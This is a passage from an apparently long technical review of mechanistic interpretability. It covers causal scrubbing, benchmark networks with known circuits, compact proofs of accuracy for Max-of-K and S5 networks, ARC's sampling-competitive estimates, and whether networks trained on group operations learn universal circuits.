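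Stanford AI Lab also points out that researchers have to choose which mappings to test and may miss the structure that is actually there. For example, Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* compares the language model Alpaca with four algorithms for a task about prices. The comparison can show which of the four fits best, but not whether an untested algorithm would fit better.

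Swaps can also put a network into states it never reaches by itself, such as the one with both neurons active. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts a dispute about this. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues objected that an intervention may misrepresent the mechanism by activating a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in normal operation. The developers of the method they criticised replied, among other things, that its explanations still help people predict and control the network. This argument defends the usefulness of the explanations but not their faithfulness.

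### Causal scrubbing a bracket classifier

Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that a hypothesis allows at once and gives a single score. Chan and colleagues tried it on a transformer with three layers, each with two attention heads, that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer was 99.99% accurate on random strings.

In the proposed explanation, the network combines two tests, and a string is balanced exactly when it passes both. A string passes the count test if it has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one. It passes the horizon test if, from every position to the end of the string, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because nothing closes its last bracket. The string "())" fails only the count test, because it has one opening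 bracket and two closing ones.

In their hypothesis, a head in the first layer computes the share of opening brackets from each position to the end, and later layers turn these shares into test results. Two heads then pass the count result to the output, and a third passes on the horizon result. To scrub the part about these last three heads, one does the following:

1. Pick a reference string, such as "(())", and note the correct answer, "balanced".
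2. For each count head, pick a random string with the same count result, and use the head's output on that string. Even the unbalanced "())(" is allowed.
3. For the horizon head, pick a random string with the same horizon result, such as "())", and use the head's output on it.
4. Take everything else that feeds directly into the output from another random string.
5. Compute the network's answer from this mixture, and measure its loss against the correct answer for the reference string.

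If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced", even though none of its parts has processed the reference string. When a hypothesis also covers earlier layers, the procedure works backwards and picks new strings for the inputs to each head. Unlike causal abstraction, the procedure doesn't compare the network's output with the proposed algorithm's.

Chan and colleagues converted the loss into a percentage recovered, where 100% is the intact network's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss of 4.30 that results from shuffling the network's answers between strings.

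| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads carry the results, but the count test ignores the first bracket | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with the full count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also specifies how the count heads get their result | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Also specifies how the horizon head gets its result | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Specifies both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

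Chan and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis is reasonably, but not completely, accurate. The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because each detail allows more replacements and the errors add up. The first two rows show that a better version can score higher than a worse one. But the 88% score alone did not reveal that the first version had left out part of the count test.

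The percentages also make the hypothesis look better than it is. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered. That is more than the full hypothesis achieves. The scrubbed network is more accurate, at 82% against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but its loss is higher because it is very confident even when it is wrong.

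A score can also rise for a bad reason. The horizon head takes input from every position, and evidence of imbalance at any one of them can make it signal "unbalanced". When Chan and colleagues drew each position's input from a separate string, some of the strings carried such evidence, and an early version of the hypothesis scored 77%. They then claimed that only certain parts of each input mattered, and drew those parts from separate strings too. This more specific claim scored 84%, but they consider the improvement unjustified because it came from the extra mixing, which diluted the evidence of imbalance. They suggest letting an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis allows.

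The method does reject poor explanations. For a small language model that continues repeated phrases, a first hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance, and a revised one with more pathways recovered 86%. But in a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, one of its authors wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a retrospective review, an author described the negative results as the core contribution and wrote that they had led the team to give up interpretability research. The author doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models, and advised researchers to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks instead. Another commenter disagreed that the work had little influence.

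Causal scrubbing can't test a claim if no other input in the dataset has the required property. This stated limit matters less for operation tables. In S5, every product comes from 120 input pairs, so there is always another pair with the same product to swap in.

### Networks with a known circuit

To find out whether a test accepts wrong explanations, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) makes such networks by translating a program into the weights of a transformer. The program uses a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. Operations on a single position become layers of neurons, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. Tracr arranges the operations in order and gives each variable its own dimensions in the vectors that pass between layers.

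One example program computes the share of symbols so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a layer of neurons marks each position with 1 if it contains an x and 0 if it doesn't. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. Of the network's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the share. Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it to this network and comparing the result with the program.

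Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and its variables never share dimensions, which is rarely true of trained networks. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the vectors, with a penalty for any change in a layer's output. The x-counting network still worked when compressed to six dimensions.

A compressed network that sorts numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original stored each number's target position as a one-hot vector, but the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. Training had changed the method despite the penalty, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar"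 for an interpretability method.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to contain a chosen circuit. Each network must give the right answers and respond to interchange interventions on the circuit as the compiled network does. Swapping the value of any component outside the circuit must also leave the answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues added this condition because components outside the circuit otherwise still affected the output. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit from a language model.

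They used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based on circuits people had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two methods.

This ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training continued until every swap had the required effect. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, so it may do better on ordinary networks. But small gradients don't fully explain the ranking, since another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

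The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes ordinary networks hard to interpret. Each of its networks performs one small task with one circuit, whereas a trained adder can run several algorithms in parallel. The known circuits consist of attention heads and whole layers of neurons, but the S5 dispute is about how the neurons within one layer work together. Because the benchmark's networks are trained with interchange interventions, it can't show how often a wrong explanation would pass an interchange intervention test on a network trained without them.

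Even these known circuits do not pass every ablation test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, components outside it did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Their training allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which would produce this difference between the two tests.

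### Parts and simplifications that mislead

Researchers need a hypothesis before they can intervene, and they often get one by inspecting a single component. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied how misleading this can be. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with two kinds of brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method keeps a stack of unclosed brackets, and the top one determines which closing bracket may come next, so a researcher might expect an attention head to focus on the last unclosed bracket.

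Wen and colleagues prove that the task doesn't require this. Under certain assumptions, a network can predict perfectly as long as the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel, and many attention patterns allow that. One attends equally to every earlier position, and networks with attention fixed this way were more than 99% accurate.

Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on the same string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. All the networks were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. When Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so how much the patterns can vary depends on the architecture.

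Individual weight matrices can also mislead, because two transformers that compute different functions can contain an identical matrix. Wen and colleagues write that these findings don't contradict work on whole circuits, such as the studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Chughtai and colleagues. In the classifier from the causal scrubbing experiment, the first-layer head's attention pattern looks uninformative alone, because it is spread almost evenly over the current and later positions. Within the circuit, the head uses this pattern to average over those positions and compute the share of opening brackets.

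Simplifying a network before interpreting it can also mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bracket languages and code completion, then simplified the networks' internal representations with methods such as clustering and dimensionality reduction. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs like those in training but less well on inputs that tested systematic generalisation. The simplified version sometimes failed where the original generalised, and sometimes did better than the original.

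An experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how a simplification can lose part of a computation. The experiment kept only the directions along which a network's internal representation varied most. With two directions, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the experiment kept at least four.

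Researchers who study operation tables can largely avoid this problem by comparing the simplified network with the original on every possible input. Bracket strings have no maximum length, so a simplification that works on every string tested may fail on longer ones.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measured how many explanations can pass the usual tests. Its first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on addition modulo 2. The paper tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still gave every answer correctly. For each of these 85, it then searched for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with their activations. It found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

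Starting from the algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The experimenters chose two algorithms for the task and searched for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tested only one algorithm would have seen a perfect score and might not have tried the other.

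As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the problem for networks that learn operation tables. Many of the circuits may differ only in a connection that doesn't affect the answers. Addition modulo 2 also has only four input pairs, compared with 14,400 in the S5 table, so it is easier for different explanations to fit. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. None of the experiments used a larger group, so they don't show how many explanations would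 remain for one.

The paper considers accepting several explanations, provided each one helps researchers predict or control the network. If researchers want a single explanation, they need stricter criteria than preferring the smallest circuit, which did not single one out. The paper suggests requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. The ρ-set account comes closer to this standard than GCR or the coset account, because it specifies how the weights of all neurons in a circuit fit together.

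## Can an explanation be turned into a proof about the weights?

When an explanation specifies how a network's weights fit together, as the ρ-set account does, a program can sometimes use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using such guarantees to grade explanations, because researchers who understand a network better should be able to prove a higher minimum accuracy with the same amount of computation.

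A compact proof combines a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the proof's length is measured by the amount of computation this takes. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless bound, while one that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. An explanation is valuable if it makes a high bound possible with much less computation than trying every input.

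The program has to account for everything the explanation leaves out, so it assumes that those parts take whatever values would harm accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on Max-of-K, a task in which a network reads K numbers and outputs the largest. In their main version, K is 4 and the numbers range from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random seeds, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

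The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. If the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 53% of the attention. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, raising the logit of each in proportion to its share of the attention. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" one. The cubic proof relies on a theorem about networks of this design. For the input 9, 30, 17, 22, the head's output is a weighted mixture of what it copies from the four positions, and mixing 9 and 17 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. So the program only has to check inputs that keep 30 as the maximum and 22 in last place and use at most one of 9 and 17, which means going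 through combinations of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all these combinations by treating all numbers well below the maximum as one case and assuming the worst case among them. This works because such numbers get little attention.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (mean of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
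| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick in the last row shows how understanding can raise a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a program needs the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y), where y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. A program that minimises the two terms separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, a bound of −10, because it uses a different y in each. Someone who knows that the second term depends mainly on y can move its average over z, which is ½ − 10y, into the first term. The first term is then always ½, the second is at least −½, and the bound is exactly 0.

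The amount of computation saved grows with the length of the input. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and took less than two minutes to run.

### Small errors that add up

In the table for Max-of-K, the shortest proofs use the most of the explanation and guarantee the least. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter proof replaces more of the network with a simplified version, and every simplification loses something. Among proofs of the same type, they found that more understanding went with better bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs treat a number's attention score as depending only on its size, and these gave higher bounds for networks in which this was more nearly true. In the clearest case, how nearly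 it was true accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

A harder problem is error with no visible structure. The simplified attention scores were very close to the real ones. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that produce the scores, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. For example, if 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that can't use the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Each further multiplication can widen the gap. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

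### A verifier for S5

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on S5. Their program, called a verifier, receives the weights and a description that assigns each neuron to an irrep, a pair of vectors in a ρ-set and a vector h. It doesn't take the description on trust, so a false description can't push the guarantee above the true accuracy. It has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the ρ-set formula exactly.
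2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each input pair, calculate the most that this lead could shrink because the real weights differ from the idealised ones. Wu and colleagues call this the logit distance.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance. The real network must be right on all of them, so their share of the 14,400 pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

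Suppose the margin is 5. If, in the real network, the right answer's logit is 1 lower and no wrong answer's logit is more than 2 higher, the distance is 3 and the right answer still leads by at least 2.

Brute force computes a logit for each of the |G| candidates on each of the |G|² input pairs, and each logit is a sum over m neurons. This takes on the order of m|G|³ multiplications, or about 221 million for S5 with 128 neurons. To do better, the verifier has to reduce the work in both step 2 and step 3 by a factor of |G|.

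The explanation reduces the computation needed in step 2 because an exact ρ-set circuit's score for c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Its margin is therefore the same for every input pair, so the verifier needs to run the idealised network on only one pair.

In step 3, the verifier avoids going through the candidates one by one. Let r be the list of neuron activations in the real network for some input pair, U(c) the list of output weights for candidate c, and B(c) the bias. Write r′, U′(c) and B′(c) for the same quantities in the idealised network, and ‖·‖ for the length of a list treated as a vector. The two networks' logits for c then differ by at most

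‖U(c) − U′(c)‖ · ‖r‖ + ‖U′(c)‖ · ‖r − r′‖ + |B(c) − B′(c)|

The parts that contain c do not depend on the inputs, so the verifier can find their largest values once. For each input pair, it then computes only the lengths of r and r − r′ and the exact change in the right answer's logit. Each of these takes about m operations, so all pairs together take on the order of m|G|² operations, or about 1.8 million for S5.

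This shortcut makes the limit looser. If two neurons have errors of 0.1 and −0.1 and both have an output weight of 1, the errors cancel in the logit, but the formula still allows an error of 0.2.

### Results on 100 networks

Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network on average and confirmed a mean accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. Few networks were near that average. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for about as many.

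The verifier and the ρ-set account both failed in networks where the vector h varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. In these networks, one input pair can't represent all the others. One could still compute the margin for every pair separately, but that would take as much computation as brute force.

The 55 networks with neither fault had a mean guarantee of 91.7%. The other 45 added practically nothing to the overall mean of 50.4%, since 55% of 91.7% is also 50.4%. Wu and colleagues found the two faults by inspecting networks on which the verifier had done badly, so they defined the group that averaged 91.7% partly in response to the verifier's results. The overall mean is therefore a fairer measure of how well the account covers networks trained on S5.

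The time saving was also only a factor of three in seconds, compared with 120 in the order of growth, because orders of growth leave out constant factors. The 0.75 seconds exclude the search for the description of the network. One step of that search, which sorts the neurons' vectors into clusters, was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the description that gave the highest guarantee. This choice is legitimate because every guarantee is valid. However, finding an explanation and then checking it may take longer than trying all 14,400 pairs.

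Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for the coset account. It averages the neurons' input weights over cosets to get an idealised network, and assumes the worst case for anything the account doesn't specify. It guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, because the distances were always larger than the margins. The coset account doesn't cover the bias on the logits, so they trained networks without one for this test, but the guarantee was still 0%.

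Even the ρ-set verifier works only for accuracy. When Wu and colleagues adapted it to bound the loss, which also depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, they got no meaningful bound.

### Why a high guarantee counts for more than a zero

A high guarantee from a short computation is strong evidence for an explanation. The formula in step 3 compares the two networks neuron by neuron, so an idealised network that reaches the same answers by another method will give a low guarantee. For example, the two networks for addition modulo 2 have identical logits, but the first tests whether the inputs differ and the second counts the ones. If the verifier used the second as the idealised version of the first, the distance would be at least 3 for three of the four input pairs, which exceeds the margin of ½. The verifier would therefore guarantee only 25% accuracy, although the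 first network is always right.

A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence about whether an explanation is right. The coset explanation got a guarantee of zero even though it describes individual neurons correctly. No formal rule exists for turning an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Yip and colleagues' error bounds for modular addition were similarly loose, although the neurons they studied did integrate accurately.

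Wu and colleagues see interventions and compact proofs as complementary, because the informative results from interventions are the failures. Compact proofs also favor simplicity, which interventions do not measure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggested that the problem of accumulating errors might be easier if researchers replaced proofs with estimates that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, meant as test cases for such estimates.

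ARC calls an estimate of a network's accuracy mechanistic if it is derived from the structure of the weights rather than from trial runs. The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. ARC compares the two methods by their mean squared error for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, with 10,000 random inputs, it typically measures an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 percentage points without any understanding of the network.

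ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks update a few ReLU neurons after each number.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

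The smallest network has two neurons. In a perfect version that ARC wrote by hand, their final values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, so the active neuron shows which number is smaller. The trained network comes close to this. When the numbers are nearly equal, its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,000. It makes mistakes only when the numbers are so close that this mismatch changes the sign. For normally distributed numbers, that happens about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

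ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the surprise in the facts about the weights that had to be checked for the explanation and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the 10-weight network, the total is about 40 bits, more than half of which come from the near-equality of a₀ and a₁. ARC considers this plausibly low enough for a full understanding.

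That analysis goes through the network's linear regions one at a time, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-weight network, it had to look for the roles of individual neurons, and it identified 5 of the 16. One approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if they are all negative, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others involve the maximum of the list with one number left out, which is useful because it equals the second-largest number when the largest is left out. ARC used such maxima to handwrite a 22-neuron network with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained neurons to the handwritten ones. Producing an estimate for the 432-weight network that matches sampling is now an open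 challenge, and ARC says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

The S5 networks reduce to about 46,000 numbers, roughly a hundred times as many as this network has, so size alone doesn't explain why this one is so difficult. The symmetry of the S5 group lets one input pair stand for all the others, but there is no comparable shortcut for a list of ten arbitrary numbers.

In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is something an algorithm uses to produce an estimate, and it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A researcher could therefore have an estimate that beats sampling without knowing which algorithm the network learned.

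### Attempts on larger networks

The clearest success against sampling so far is on untrained networks with random weights, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its means, its correlations and, in more precise versions, its departures from a normal distribution. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling at computing budgets across seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for polynomial activations, a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. Random weights are a favourable case for methods that rely on typical behaviour,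 because unrelated errors tend to cancel. Trained weights also contain learned structure, which ARC still can't account for in AlgZoo's larger networks.

Another obstacle is that someone has to write a new compact proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations in many layers of a model as combinations of one shared set of features. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder. The paper tested this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The resulting bounds gave some information about individual layers of neurons but none about the model as a whole.

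The errors accumulate here too. Each layer multiplies the limit on the error by the most that the layer can stretch a difference, then adds a new error. If every layer could triple a difference and added an error of 0.01, the limit would be 0.40 after four layers. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalising such overlaps while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The bounds for the whole model were still too loose to guarantee anything.

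Other recent work proves narrower claims than accuracy on a whole task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that an observation about a transformer's attention on one input holds for a limited range of changes to that input. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to explanations of individual transformer blocks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. After attempts to verify circuits discovered in trained networks had failed, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) built networks whose circuits a solver could check. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models.

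## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same circuit?

Chughtai and colleagues split the universality hypothesis into two claims. Strong universality holds that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that they share underlying principles, but that each network implements these with its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For operation tables, they count irreps as the features and the weights that compute with them as the circuits. Two networks trained on S5 from different random seeds should therefore use the same irreps under strong universality, but could use different ones under weak universality, as long as they use them in the same kind of way.

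### Seven groups and fifty seeds

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides (D59 and D61), the permutations of five and of six objects (S5 and S6), and the even permutations of five objects (A5). For each group they trained four networks with one hidden layer and four one-layer transformers, for a total of 56 networks.

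In every group, a few irreps accounted for at least 93% of the embeddings and unembeddings on average. Deleting the ρ(ab) parts of the neurons raised the average loss to between 6 and 292, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues also write that keeping only those parts does not affect performance, but their own figures support this only for some groups:

| Group | Hidden-layer network: intact loss | Only ρ(ab) kept | Transformer: intact loss | Only ρ(ab) kept |
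|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0036 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 |
| D59 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D61 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| S5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 | 0.00077 |

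For the three permutation groups the loss falls, but for addition it rises several hundredfold in the hidden-layer networks and far more in the transformers. Even a loss of 0.26 is well below the 4.8 of uniform guessing, so the ρ(ab) parts still account for most of the performance on addition. Each figure averages four networks, so a single bad one could cause much of the rise.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different seeds, and the irreps that the networks learned varied. Most networks used two, typically the sign and standard irreps, but some used more. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the hidden-layer networks, although transformers have more parameters.

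The order in which the networks learned irreps also varied, although the sign irrep consistently came first. In the main network, it appeared after about 250 passes through the training data, and the standard irrep after about 50,000. After the sign irrep, the networks did not learn irreps strictly in order of dimension. Chughtai and colleagues therefore reject strong universality and accept the weak form. They still hope for a "periodic table" of features, a fixed list from which each network learns a subset.

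Strong universality in this sense could not have held for addition modulo a prime. Multiplying every number by 5 leaves the table for addition modulo 113 intact, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b), but it turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 5. The numbers enter the network as abstract symbols and the starting weights are random, so nothing in the task or the design favours one frequency over another. S5 is a better test, because no renaming of its elements that keeps its table intact turns one irrep into a different one. Networks trained on S5 did show a preference for some irreps, which Wu and colleagues later traced in part to the number of neurons each irrep needs.

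The case for weak universality depended on the claim that all the networks run GCR, but later work on S5 replaced that account. The finding that each network builds its neurons from a few irreps still holds, but these neurons do not fit together the same way in every network.

In an independent course project, *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"*, the GitHub user mapreader4 (2024) tested part of these results by training four hidden-layer networks to add modulo 113. Each network's logits and embeddings were concentrated on a few frequencies, with little overlap between networks. mapreader4 counts this as confirming three of the original findings: every network uses GCR, the irreps vary between seeds, and the number of irreps varies too. The project could not test the order of learning or the preference for simple irreps, because that requires a group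 whose irreps differ in complexity. It also did not examine the neurons or repeat the deletions, so it could not distinguish GCR from other algorithms that produce similar logits.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks could also use the same frequencies but combine the inputs differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and described two procedures that both place the numbers on a circle. The clock, which is the procedure of Nanda and colleagues, adds the angles of a and b. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle.

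A clock face shows how the midpoint of two numbers can identify their sum modulo 12. The midpoints of 1 and 5 and of 2 and 4 both lie in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 9 and 9, which also add up to 6 modulo 12, lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with this sum have their midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the right line, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

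Because of this weakness, a pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(ω(a−b)/2)|. In a pizza, unlike in a clock, the right answer's logit therefore depends on the distance between the inputs. No two inputs are exactly opposite modulo 59, but the factor still falls to 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite.

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance. It takes the spread of the right answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, and divides it by the spread among all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is 100% if the responses are identical, as they are in a pizza. They applied both measures to a transformer with constant attention, which weights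 the two inputs equally, and to one with ordinary trained attention:

| | Constant attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only the six largest components of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that the first network uses the pizza algorithm and the second uses the clock algorithm. The gradient result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because constant attention adds the two embeddings before they reach the neurons. The gradients with respect to a and b therefore have to be nearly equal, whatever the neurons do next.

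A more informative experiment kept only one circle in the embedding, leaving the network with a single frequency. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if it uses the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In the trained-attention network, the correct answer's logit did not depend on a − b even with one circle.

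The intact constant-attention network is always right because its circles compensate for one another's weaknesses. Each of its three main circles also has a companion circle at twice the frequency, which helps most when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the main circle, like the second wave that Yip and colleagues later found inside individual neurons.

### From one procedure to the other

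Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention mixed the trained pattern with the constant one. They varied the trained pattern's share, which they call the attention rate, from 0 to 1. Networks with a low rate mostly behaved like pizzas and networks with a high rate like clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between.

Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the linear layers in a wider network work with longer vectors, while attention still assigns one number to each position. They also expect hybrid networks, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

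Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks they trained out of this comparison. They included only those with almost perfectly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and they did not work out how those networks add. Even so, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists their study among those supporting the claim that networks reliably learn circular structure for modular addition.

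But the filter may have been too strict, so the 34% is not a reliable count of the networks that use waves. The filter tests whether each of the four main directions of variation in the embedding is a single wave. If an embedding consists entirely of two circles of equal size, those directions are not unique and can each be an even mixture of two waves. The embedding would then score about 0.5 and fail, because the filter requires 0.995.

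### One algorithm for both?

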